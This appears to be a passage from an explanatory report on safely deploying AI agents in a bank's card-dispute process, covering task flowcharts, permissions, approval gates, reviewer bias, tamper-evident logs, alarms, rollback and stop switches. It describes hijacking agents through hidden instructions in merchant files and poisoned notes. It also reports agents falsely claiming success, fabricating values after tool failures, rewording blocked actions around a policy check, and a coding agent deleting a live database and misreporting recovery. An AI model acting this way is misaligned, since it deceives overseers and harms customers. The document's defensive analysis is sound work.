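To build the flowchart, a language model splits the policy into small tasks. Each task gets the relevant part of the policy, the tools it needs and a fixed format for its result. People review the flowchart, and the bank freezes it before any case arrives. During a case, a program called the coordinator gives a model one task at a time. The coordinator, rather than the model, checks the format of the result, stores the facts that later tasks will need, and picks the next task from those the flowchart allows.

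They tested STAGE on Smart Dispute, a benchmark of 50 synthetic card disputes based on an internal bank policy. Its flowchart has 26 tasks and 9 decision points. For comparison, they also ran the same models as single agents with the complete policy. The success rates below count only cases that a system solved in all three runs.

| Model | Single agent | STAGE | Cost per case, single agent | Cost per case, STAGE |
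|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54% | 96% | 0.7 cents | 2.7 cents |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24% | 90% | 3.6 cents | 20.9 cents |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 24% | 70% | 7.0 cents | 5.6 cents |

Even the most expensive of these would cost the fictional bank only about $1,045 a day for 5,000 disputes. The models are inexpensive, and stronger models may gain less from the structure.

Giving each task only its own part of the policy greatly improved success rates. When the researchers kept the flowchart but gave every task the full policy, Haiku's success rate fell from 90 to 16 percent, below the 24 percent it achieved as a single agent. GPT-5.6 Luna's fell from 96 to 64 percent. Letting the model choose the next task also lowered success rates, to 34 percent for Haiku and 84 percent for Luna.

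STAGE also reduced false passes, which are runs counted as successes even though the agent skipped a required step. They occur because the table counts any run as a success if it ends correctly and the agent attempts nothing forbidden. On the longest cases, the single agents met this standard in 71.9 to 77.2 percent of runs, depending on the model, but no run completed every required step. STAGE completed every required step and reached the right outcome in 70.2 to 91.2 percent of runs.

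The benchmark is proprietary, so outsiders can't check the cases or repeat the test. The researchers work for the bank that built the system, and the system was in an internal pilot when they wrote. They did not test STAGE against attacks. Its structure should help, because a task that reads a merchant's file can run without access to the credit tool, but that is an inference from the design. They also did not measure how much work it takes to build a flowchart or update it when the policy changes.

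Luo and colleagues also warn that an error in building the flowchart would systematically enforce the wrong procedure, much as a faulty policy document would.

### The 480 dollar case under these limits

Under these limits, the bank's app opens the case for the customer and the $480 payment. An agent reads her message and chooses "unauthorised debit card purchase" from the list. It blocks her card and requests the credit, and the bank's system fills in the account and the amount. When the shop's PDF arrives, a model without tools answers the fixed questions about it. Another agent receives those answers, compares them with her payment history and recommends an outcome.

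| What a hijacked agent could do | With a service account | Under the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Read customer records | 2 million customers | 1 customer |
| Change customer records | 2 million customers | 1 customer |
| Give a credit | To any account | 480 dollars, once, to the debited account |
| Change contact details | Yes | No |
| Send data to the shop | Anything it can read | Approved documents from this case |

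If the debit card draws on a joint account, the fault can still affect her husband too. The shop can also still send false evidence and win a dispute it should lose. But the loss is now 480 dollars, and the shop can't use the PDF to reach anyone else's account.

The limits offer some protection against poisoned notes. If a shop's history contains only fixed fields, such as the number of disputes and their outcomes, there is nowhere to store a false claim that the courier always checks identity. Wrong outcomes would still distort those numbers. Permissions also don't protect against a faulty policy or model that affects all 5,000 daily disputes, because the agent would make those mistakes through actions it is allowed to take.

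### Seeing linked accounts

A fraud investigator could object that an agent limited to one customer's records will miss important evidence. Those records won't show whether the customer's husband made the 480 dollar purchase on the family tablet, or whether someone is disputing payments from ten accounts that share a phone number.

The bank could give the agent a masked view of the linked accounts. An ordinary program would search them and return only a short answer, for example that the purchase came from a device the household had used before. This keeps private details from the agent, along with any instructions an attacker has hidden in the records. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest something similar for a booking assistant, which can see when a person is free but can't read the descriptions of her appointments, where an attacker could also hide instructions.

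A masked view can answer only the questions the bank anticipated, so the agent could miss a new kind of fraud. Many short answers can also together reveal data the bank meant to hide. Garby and colleagues describe how an attacker could rerun a program under CaMeL and learn hidden data one yes-or-no answer at a time. Booth and colleagues ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined. The bank should therefore limit how many questions the agent can ask in each case.

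Read-only access to the full records would reveal more, and a hijacked agent couldn't change them. But it could still leak them, and the Salesloft Drift thieves did great damage just by reading and exporting data. Read-only access is much safer if the agent also can't send anything to the customer, the merchant or the internet.

That restriction is easier to apply to a separate investigative agent that could read the accounts linked to a case but could not change anything or contact anyone outside the bank. It would return one of a few fixed findings, such as "possible family purchase", and an employee could view the evidence behind it. The process would be somewhat slower, and the bank would have to maintain another agent. But if 2 percent of disputes needed this agent, it would handle only 100 cases a day, and masked views would be enough for the other 4,900.

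Ordinary code should decide which cases go to the investigative agent, using criteria such as a third dispute from the same device within a month. If the disputes agent could call the investigative agent directly, hostile text in one case might trigger a search of other customers' accounts, much as Costello's support ticket brought in a more powerful agent. The investigative agent also needs a short-lived key, limited to the accounts linked to that case. Otherwise, it could read the records of all 2 million customers, like the service account.

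## Which changes need a person's approval?

Tight permissions cap the loss in the 480 dollar case, but they can't show whether the agent is right to reject the customer's claim. Some permitted actions should therefore wait at an approval gate until a person, or a fixed rule in code, releases them. If the bank puts a person at every gate, it will need many reviewers, who will probably stop reading carefully.

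### A rule for placing the gates

The fictional bank could let code release a change without a person's approval if the bank can undo the change later, no more than 1,000 dollars is at stake, only one customer's records are affected, and the change doesn't make a later security check easier to pass. A person would have to approve any other change. The 1,000 dollar limit is only an example, and a real bank would set its own limit based on its losses.

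| Change | Can the bank undo it? | Money at stake | Accounts affected | Weakens later security? | Who releases it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case note | Yes, by adding a correction | None directly | One | No | Code |
| Provisional credit | Usually, unless she has spent it | 480 dollars | One | No | Code |
| Denied claim | Not entirely | 480 dollars | One | No | A person |
| Changed phone number | Only the entry itself | Everything in the accounts that use it | All that share the contact record | Yes | A person |
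| Unfrozen card | Not the purchases made meanwhile | Whatever the card can spend | One, or a joint account | Yes | A person |
| Bulk update | Slowly | Depends on the field | Up to 2 million | Possibly | Two people, after a trial on a few accounts |

A wrong credit costs the bank at most 480 dollars, but a wrong denial of the same amount could make the customer's rent cheque bounce, and repaying her a month later wouldn't undo that. The bank also has less reason to look for wrongful denials, because they save it money.

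An employee could restore the old phone number in seconds, but a thief might already have received the security codes at the new one. Unfreezing a card is similarly riskier than freezing one, because a mistake can give a thief a working card rather than just inconvenience the customer. The disputes agent has no tool for changing phone numbers or unfreezing cards, so the approval steps for those changes belong in the separate processes that handle them.

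The agent may write a case note without a person's approval only if the note won't be used in any other case. So a person should approve anything the agent adds to the bank's shared notes on a shop.

The amount limit also needs to apply to the total of several changes. Otherwise, a fraudster could dispute ten purchases of 900 dollars each without a person reviewing any of them. The bank could apply the limit to the total credits a customer receives in a month.

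The bank must also decide what happens when nobody answers an approval request. If a large provisional credit is still waiting near the end of Regulation E's 10 business days, the system should release it, because a reviewer's delay doesn't extend the deadline. An unanswered request to change a phone number should expire.

Staff at Commonwealth Bank approve new fraud rules before they take effect, which puts a human check on changes that affect many accounts. The bank says its fraud agent has helped write or update three quarters of its card fraud rules. It processes over 20 million payments a day on average, so one badly written rule could block many of them.

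### Maker and checker

Long before they had AI, banks used the maker-checker rule, which bars whoever prepares a change from releasing it. Fraud then usually takes two people, and a second person can catch mistakes. When an AI agent prepares a change, releasing it should require a login that the agent doesn't have. If anyone edits the change after approval, the approval should lapse.

The checker also shouldn't be the person who asked for the change. If an employee tells an AI assistant to issue a credit and then approves it, the same person has requested and approved the credit, even though the bank's records show two names.

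Having a second AI model check changes would save staff time, but models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports tests in which each model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider or family, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. If the disputes agent treats a courier record with no house number as proof of delivery, a checker from the same family may well make the same mistake.

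A checker from another provider may share the agent's mistakes too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different providers.

Suppose the agent and the checker are each wrong in 10 percent of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 1 percent, or 50 of the fictional bank's 5,000 daily disputes. With a correlation of 0.21, both would be wrong in 2.9 percent (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.21 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 145 disputes a day. The 0.21 is a correlation between judges, so the correlation between an agent and its checker could be higher or lower.

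The agent's explanation can also sway an AI checker. In the tests that *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports, AI overseers rejected 39 percent of correct work when they saw no account of how another model had produced it. With a detailed account, they rejected 60 percent, while the share of errors they missed fell from 1.4 percent to zero. Even at the 39 percent rate, a checker would wrongly stop almost 6,000 of the fictional bank's 15,000 daily changes if nearly all of them were correct, and people would have to sort through those. In the tests, labelling each piece of evidence with the option it concerned cut the rate of false rejections by up to 32 percentage points.

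### How many reviewers the bank needs

Reviewing all 15,000 changes at two minutes each would take 500 hours a day and need about 71 reviewers working seven hours each. If only 8 percent went to a person, the 1,200 reviews would take 40 hours and need about six reviewers.

The gate rule could plausibly send about 8 percent of changes to reviewers. If the bank rejects one dispute in five, reviewers will see 1,000 denied claims a day, and large credits and unclear cases might add another 200. A real bank would need to calculate its share from its own disputes.

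*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to a person can make a system less safe. A reviewer who gets five requests a day can read each one carefully, but one who gets three hundred, almost all harmless, may approve a malicious one out of habit.

Shrinking the queue alone wouldn't solve this problem for the fictional bank. Each of the six reviewers would still see 200 changes a day, nearly as many as each of the 71. Two minutes is also very little time for a denied claim, because the reviewer should open the shop's PDF. At ten minutes each, the 1,200 reviews would take 200 hours and about 29 reviewers, who would each see about 41 cases a day. That is still far fewer than the 71 reviewers needed to skim everything.

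### How often people approve the wrong action

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), its strength appears to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. The recent experiments below tested volunteers, paid testers and people doing programming tasks, so their rates are only a rough guide to how bank employees would perform.

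In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to decide on every action approved these seven 40.3 percent of the time (96 of 238 decisions). Twelve of the 34 people in this group let the assistant read their recent bank transactions to help with a trip budget. Some participants may simply have welcomed the extra help, since 30 of the 34 allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

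Another group in the same experiment set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about actions beyond the task, the group approved 66.8 percent of them. For a bank, this is a reason to remove any permission that no dispute requires, instead of letting the agent ask for it.

Reviewers catch fewer dangerous requests as a session goes on. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, and the testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time. They refused about 17 percent of these commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. A bank reviewer who spends two minutes on each change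 would reach the fiftieth in an hour and forty minutes.

An automated AI check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making this check the default, and the testers had little to lose because they were working in a test environment. Still, the gap is so large that a bank should consider an AI check as an extra filter. The check would probably help less with denied claims, because a dangerous command is often recognisable from its text, but recognising a wrongful denial requires reading the evidence. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

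In the company's usage data, users approved 97 percent of requests for individual actions but rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented. They may have had more opinions about plans, but they clearly didn't approve them automatically. So a bank would probably get more careful reviews by asking an employee to judge the outcome of a dispute once than by asking her to approve every tool call.

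Reviewers may also see no sign of a mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and an AI agent that sometimes introduced errors. Participants readily noticed errors that made a test fail, but they often missed errors that passed the tests and were still highly confident. Some ran only general checks that couldn't have exposed the problem. A missing notice in a dispute could be similarly hard to spot, because the balance and the outcome on the reviewer's screen can both be correct.

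Other research is more encouraging about human judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy with the general public and found that both groups discounted correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work. So did three of the nine, and those three found much weaker bias than the other six.

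Wrong AI suggestions can still mislead experts. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with deliberately wrong AI suggestions. The wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced ones.

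A bank can measure its own reviewers by slipping cases with known errors into the queue and counting how many they catch.

### What the reviewer must see

Approval requests often don't give people enough information to decide whether to approve them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 incident reports about AI agents and found 31 that involved requests that didn't make a command's effect clear.

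*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a better screen helps. In one example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor "report.csv", which looks harmless but contains raw invoice data. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each of four screens, made 960 decisions about requests like this. Half of the requests broke the user's restrictions.

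| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's restrictions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

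Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last screen only reorganised the facts, and its benefit is uncertain. After adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer forbidden requests with it than with the log, but the 95 percent interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with each of the two screens.

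Even with the last screen, people approved about a quarter of the forbidden requests and refused one in seven legitimate ones. If nearly all of the fictional bank's 1,200 daily changes were legitimate, its reviewers would wrongly refuse about 170 a day at that rate.

To judge the denial in the $480 case, the reviewer needs to see the customer's own message and the shop's PDF, opened to the courier's record. The agent's summary can't replace them, because it might contain an invented house number. Next to the PDF page, the screen should show the text the model received from it, including any hidden text. The reviewer also needs to see the exact change, which is to reject the claim, take back $480 and send the attached letter.

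The screen should then list the reasons against the change, for example that the courier's record gives no house number and that the customer has never bought from this shop before. The agent shouldn't write this list alone, because it would leave out whatever it had overlooked. Ordinary code can add some reasons by running fixed checks on the file. Hossain and colleagues' screens didn't list reasons against a request, so their experiment doesn't show how much such a list would help.

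In the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed errors in long lists of an agent's actions. A redesigned display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong. The researchers suspect that green check marks beside requirements the agent hadn't met contributed to this.

Approving a change should also take the same effort as refusing it. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong figures. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

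ServiceNow's tool for disputed bank transfers asks employees for a reason only when they disagree with the agent. A bank could ask employees for a short reason whether they agree or disagree, such as which document settled the matter.

### When the system holds back the submission

A bank can also let the agent prepare a change but not submit it. CXBench normally works this way, with a separate program submitting what the simulated customer has confirmed. Yu and colleagues used the same 120 tasks to compare this arrangement with one in which GPT-5.4 could submit drafts itself.

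| Who submits | Right outcome | Right outcome and process |
|---|---|---|
| The system | 64.17% | 20.83% |
| The agent | 67.50% | 0.83% |
| The agent, without the checks specific to direct submission | 67.50% | 18.33% |

The original scoring caused most of the fall from 20.83 to 0.83 percent. It forbade the agent to submit anything, so an agent that used its new submission tools failed for that reason alone. When Yu and colleagues rescored the same runs without the checks specific to direct submission, the agent fully succeeded in 22 of the 120 tasks, compared with 25 when the system submitted. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 10 percentage points worse to 5 better when the agent submits, so the experiment doesn't show that holding back submission makes the agent follow the rest of the process more faithfully.

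With a gate, the program submits only what the customer has confirmed, even if the agent is careless or hijacked. That guarantee matters most during an attack, which this comparison didn't test, so the comparison doesn't show that a gate is useless.

The result also doesn't show how well a bank's employees would review changes. The simulated customer only compared the draft with the facts she knew. She couldn't see the agent's tool calls and didn't judge whether it had given her the required notices.

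### Does every decision need a person?

In late 2025, the Bank of England held three roundtables with banks and insurers about their use of AI. According to its summary (Bank of England, 2026), the rise of AI agents had challenged the idea of a "human in the loop", meaning a person who checks or approves what a system does. Several participants wanted risk management to focus more on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. At a February 2026 meeting, members of the Bank's AI consortium from industry and universities said that keeping a person in the loop may come under increasing strain (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026).

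Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has since said that relying on a person for all agent actions is "unlikely to be realistic", Seers (2026) reports. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft wants only higher-impact or uncertain actions to go to people, and that Anthropic and Perplexity warn that people who see too many requests stop examining them. All three companies sell AI agents, which are worth more to customers if fewer people have to review their actions.

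The best argument against having a person approve every change is that a reviewer who spends two minutes on each one may catch few errors, yet her approval makes the process look safe. She also sees only one case at a time. If the agent misreads every courier record that lacks a house number, a program that compares thousands of outcomes is more likely to find the pattern.

Others hold that people must stay involved in decisions that affect consumers. At an event held by the British technology trade association techUK (2026), industry panellists called human oversight non-negotiable but agreed that firms need to rethink what it means in practice. They heard that only around 2 percent of UK consumers are comfortable with AI making fully autonomous decisions for them. Some supervisors also expect human oversight.

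The strongest example for this side is a customer whose claim the bank wrongly rejects. She may have been in hospital on the day of the supposed delivery, and a person can take that into account even if the agent's fixed questions don't cover it. Monitoring might show months later that the bank had treated people like her badly, but she needs the 480 dollars now. The studies of experts doing their own work also give some reason to hope that trained disputes staff would catch more errors than volunteers.

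The two positions are compatible for most changes, because the firms' objection is strongest against having a person approve every action, and the case for consumers is strongest for decisions that go against them. At the fictional bank, a person should therefore review the 1,000 claims denied each day. The benefit depends on how often reviewers catch errors. If 50 of those denials were wrong, reviewers who caught errors as often as people using the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment would save about 38 customers a day from a wrongful denial. At the rate of Anthropic's testers, they would save about seven.

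## How can a bank notice and reverse what an agent did?

Reviewers will miss some wrongful denials, and they never see the changes that code releases automatically. The fictional bank therefore has to find and repair mistakes after they happen, preferably before they cause a customer harm, such as a bounced rent cheque. Its ability to do this depends largely on what it recorded when the mistakes happened.

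### What the log must record

An ordinary bank log might show only that a program changed a balance at 14:32. An investigator who wants to rebuild the case needs much more. This is what the entry for the provisional credit in the 480 dollar case could contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and case | 3 March, 14:32:07, with the case number |
| Agent and model | Version of the agent, the model, its instructions and the disputes policy |
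| Credential | The key for this case, valid from 14:15 to 14:45 |
| Documents read | Her message and the payment record, each with a fingerprint of its exact contents |
| Tool call and parameters | "Give provisional credit", with the case number |
| Old and new values | Balance of 600 dollars before, 1,080 dollars after |
| System's reply | Credit posted, with a reference number |
| Approver | Released by code under the 1,000 dollar rule |

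The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program computes from a document. If anyone later alters the document, the program will compute a different code from it.

The log should include failed attempts too. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check and then sends a reworded version with a person's approval. An auditor who sees only the second email can't tell whether the agent worked normally or found a way around the check.

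Nian and colleagues also show that one missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many entries the log contains. Without times, for example, nobody can tell whether the bank met the 10-business-day limit. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that replayed existing agent logs and found they never included times and rarely included approvals.

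The program around the model should write the log, because the model may misreport what it read or did. The agent must not be able to edit the log. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), NIST's cybersecurity centre has asked for logs that resist tampering by agents. One method is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. An insider who controls the whole log could still rebuild the chain, so the bank should keep a signed copy with a department that doesn't run the agent.

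These protections add little delay. Nian and colleagues measured a median of 8.3 milliseconds for checking an action beforehand and writing a tamper-evident record, so a dispute with 12 tool calls would take about a tenth of a second longer.

A detailed log creates a new target for thieves because it gathers customers' messages and documents in one place. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping the full text in a separate, restricted or encrypted store and putting only protected fingerprints of it in the log.

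Even with a log, finding the cause of a failure can be hard. Shah and Kathrotia cite a benchmark of failed runs by groups of agents, on which the best of three early methods identified the step responsible in only 14.2 percent of cases.

### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

If an investigator asks an agent why it rejected a claim, the model generates a new explanation from the text in its context. The explanation will be fluent, but it may not match what produced the decision.

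*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose vision system mistakes a cyclist for a fixed sign, while its written reasoning reports no obstacles. Engineers who trusted the reasoning would look for the wrong fault. Similarly, an agent handling a dispute might deny a customer's claim because of an instruction hidden in the shop's PDF, but cite the courier's record as the reason. The bank would then rewrite its rule on courier records and leave the agent vulnerable to hidden instructions.

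Agents also misreport what they have done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports results from AppWorld, a test with simulated personal apps. Among agents that announce when they have finished, 75.8 percent of failures involved a claim of success that the database contradicted. AI judges often accepted these claims because the agents sounded confident.

Some of this is easy to fix. In the tests in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tool had failed stated a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding it, in 10 to 25 percent of cases. Adding to the prompt one sentence that named a failure state cut the rate roughly tenfold. So if the reply to a credit request gets lost, the bank's software should tell the agent explicitly that the outcome is unknown.

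An agent's false account can also delay recovery. Fortune (2025) reports that in July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. The agent told the user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data himself.

The bank should still keep the agent's stated reasons, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends. They can help an investigator decide where to look, and the investigator can then check them against the tool calls and the documents.

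### Warning signals

A log helps only if something reads it while there is still time to act. For disputes, the bank can watch for a few patterns:

| Signal | What may be wrong | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One agent requests files of customers unrelated to its case | Someone has hijacked the agent | The bank linked the case to the wrong customer |
| Many contact details change, and payments to new payees follow | Thieves are taking over accounts | Students are moving at the start of term |
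| Credits cluster on one merchant | A group is making false claims, or the agent is posting duplicates | The shop has gone bankrupt or leaked its customers' card numbers |
| The agent suddenly recommends many more denials | A new model, a faulty policy or a poisoned note | A large shop has started sending better evidence |

When an agent's credentials cover only its assigned case, it normally almost never requests unrelated files, so even one refused request is worth checking. The contact-change signal is harder to build because the disputes agent can't change a phone number, so the bank has to combine records from several systems.

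Other checks compare two counts that should match. If the bank took back 300 credits yesterday but sent only 297 notices, three customers were not told. Comparing the counts would reveal the missing notices, which a check of final balances would not.

For denials, the bank has to distinguish a real change in the denial rate from chance variation. It normally denies one dispute in five, so it would expect about 21 denials among the roughly 104 disputes decided in half an hour, with a standard deviation of about four. Suppose an alarm sounds when denials reach 34 in a half hour. If a faulty policy doubled the denial rate to 40 percent, the alarm would sound within the first half hour about 95 percent of the time. Chance alone would set it off about once every two weeks.

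The same alarm would almost never catch a rise from 20 to 22 percent. But over a full day, that rise adds 100 denials, 3.5 times the standard deviation of 28. The bank therefore needs a fast alarm for large shifts and a slower one for small shifts.

Neither alarm would detect an agent that has misread courier records since its first day, because the baseline would already contain the mistake. In American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, Sultan Meghji, a former innovation chief at the US deposit insurer, describes thousands of slightly wrong decisions a day for months as the "quiet disaster."

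The remedy is for staff to decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the agent's answer. If 1 percent of cases share a fault and staff re-examine 50 a day, the chance that the sample includes at least one faulty case is 39 percent on any one day and 97 percent over a week, though staff still have to recognise the fault.

Few banks seem to have systems that alert them quickly to problems. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports that 19 percent of 300 banking leaders surveyed in 31 countries had real-time monitoring for drift, meaning gradual changes in how a model performs. SAS and Microsoft, which helped produce the survey, both sell AI software.

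### Rate limits and automatic stops

If a bank receives 5,000 new disputes a day and a faulty policy is used in every case, noticing the fault after thirty minutes instead of six hours reduces the number of affected disputes from 1,250 to about 104.

| Share of cases exposed | Noticed after 6 hours | Noticed after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 25 cases | 2 cases |
| 100 percent | 1,250 cases | 104 cases |
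| Record changes to check, if every case is exposed | 3,750 | 312 |

The thirty minutes have to cover the time from the first bad change to the moment the agent stops. For serious signals, a program should stop the agent first and then call a person, because an alarm emailed at three in the morning won't get the agent stopped in time.

A rate limit reduces the damage done before anyone notices a problem. The disputes agents make 15,000 changes a day between them, or about ten a minute, so the bank could cap them at 20 a minute. An attacker who could otherwise change ten records a second would then change 600 in half an hour instead of 18,000. The bank should enforce the limit in its own systems, where the agent can't raise it. The limit won't stop an attacker who changes only five records an hour, so the bank also needs limits per customer and per merchant.

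Legitimate credits may reach the limit on a busy day. If a large shop leaks its customers' card numbers, thousands of customers may complain to the bank in one morning. The system should then alert staff and queue the extra credits instead of rejecting them, since the law usually gives the bank 10 business days to issue them.

Thirty minutes is still far too long for some failures. American Banker cites Knight Capital, a US trading firm that accidentally reactivated an old program in August 2012 and lost 440 million dollars in 45 minutes. If the losses came at a steady rate, the firm would still have lost about 290 million dollars had it stopped the program after thirty minutes.

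Stopping an agent also has drawbacks, so Meghji recommends graduated controls. The bank first slows the agent, then restricts what it can do, then has people approve its actions, and finally switches it off. At the fictional bank, a cluster of credits for one merchant might justify slowing the agent and sending that merchant's cases to staff. If the agent requests an unrelated customer's file, the bank should immediately cancel the key for that case.

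### Reversing a change

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing a mistake exactly by restoring the old record. Someone must have saved the complete earlier state, the person or program making the repair must already have permission to write it back, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it.

Restoring a saved copy can destroy later work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit files, then let a second writer change them. Restoring the saved copy returned each file to its starting point but erased the second writer's changes. Merging the versions worked when the two had edited separate paragraphs, while overlapping edits needed a decision. The files were small and invented, but the same problem arises with money in an account.

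Suppose the agent credits the customer twice, and she then pays 700 dollars in rent:

| Event | Balance |
|---|---|
| Before the dispute | 600 dollars |
| Correct credit | 1,080 dollars |
| Duplicate credit | 1,560 dollars |
| Rent payment | 860 dollars |
| **Repair by restoring the balance from before the duplicate** | 1,080 dollars, which is wrong because it ignores the rent |
| **Repair by posting a new entry of minus 480 dollars** | 380 dollars, which is right |

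A compensating entry cancels the effect of a mistake but leaves the mistake visible in the ledger. For fields such as the card status or dispute type, the bank needs versioned records, which keep every earlier value with its time and author. Staff can write the old value back as a new version after checking that nobody has changed the field since the agent did.

When a case involves several actions, software engineers often use the saga pattern. *POLAR* (2026) describes how it has been adapted for AI agents. Each action has a compensating action, and after a failure the system runs these in reverse order. In a dispute, for example, the bank would withdraw the chargeback, then take back the credit and finally review the card block. This works only if each compensating action exists and succeeds, and the card network might not let the bank withdraw the chargeback.

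*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an agent restarted from a saved point may repeat outside actions unless the system has recorded which ones already took effect. A credit tool that refuses a second credit for the same case prevents the most expensive kind of repeat. The bank should also start a fresh session. In a study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, data left in the model server's temporary memory changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases after a rollback, and clearing that memory fixed all 25.

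Canceling a pending credit is easier than reversing a posted one, so the bank could hold the agent's credits for an hour before posting them. If an alarm stops the agent within thirty minutes of the first faulty credit, all the faulty credits are still pending and no balance has changed. The bank has to hold credits before they post because Regulation E gives the customer full use of the money afterwards. The bank could also hold chargebacks and documents for merchants, but it should block cards immediately because a thief may be using them.

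The bank then has to find every later decision that used the bad record. In the case of the false note that a shop's courier always checks identity, staff mark the note as withdrawn but keep it as evidence. They search the log for every case in which an agent read the note, then for cases that relied on those outcomes, and repeat until they find no more. They decide the affected claims again, starting with those closest to a legal deadline. Without the log's "documents read" field, they would have to reopen every dispute with that shop.

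A bank shouldn't assume that an AI product can notice and reverse what an agent did. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveys 435 works on agents with lasting memory and finds that only 27 offer any rollback. None reports how often recovery succeeded after the stored data was corrupted, or what it cost.

### What the bank cannot undo

Some mistakes remain even after every record is correct again.

| What happened | Why correcting the record isn't enough | What the bank can still do |
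|---|---|---|
| The shop received the customer's other addresses | The shop still has its copy | Demand deletion, warn her and watch her accounts for fraud |
| A payment to a thief has settled | The money is at another bank and may have moved on | Ask that bank to return it, and repay the customer where the bank is responsible |
| The 10 business days passed without a decision or a credit | A late credit doesn't make the bank punctual | Pay with any interest due, look for similar cases and record the breach |

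Waghmare and Sufi put the intended delivery of content to outsiders in their least reversible class, even if someone later deletes the message. A mistaken credit on a credit card also usually becomes final once the Regulation Z deadline passes. Since the bank can't repair these mistakes afterward, it should apply its holds and human approvals to these actions first.

### The stop switch

A stop switch for a disputes agent must revoke the agent's credentials and block the program that issues new ones before it turns off the model. Otherwise a thief who has copied a key can keep using it after the model is off. If keys last 30 minutes, a copy that the revocation misses will soon expire.

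The switch must also freeze actions that are waiting in queues, such as held credits, chargebacks and letters. Freezing them is better than deleting them, because most are probably correct and some are legally due.

Finally, staff need a list of open cases sorted by deadline. If the agent normally gives provisional credit on the first day, staff have nearly two weeks to handle a new dispute, but if it waits until the last day, 5,000 disputes could fall due the next morning. Handling them at half an hour each would take about 357 employees, and the 29 reviewers who check denials and other exceptions could handle only about 400 of them. The bank therefore needs ordinary code that credits any eligible customer whose deadline is about to pass. If every dispute were for 480 dollars, the bank would credit up to 2.4 million dollars a day, and it could take back any money it didn't owe after investigating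 each dispute.

Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker that a stop switch nobody has tested in production isn't a control. He wants a rehearsed plan that specifies who may use the switch, what triggers it, what replaces the agent, and who notifies the customer and the regulator, whose reporting deadlines may be short.

American Banker's headline claims that 72 percent of banks lack stop switches and failure reporting, but the survey doesn't show that. For Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), 230 US banking professionals answered questions in April. One question asked in which area of AI incident response their institution was least prepared:

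| Least prepared area | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Reporting AI failures to regulators | 37.83% |
| Procedures for switching off a model | 34.35% |
| Customer remediation or preparing for attacks | 27.82% together |

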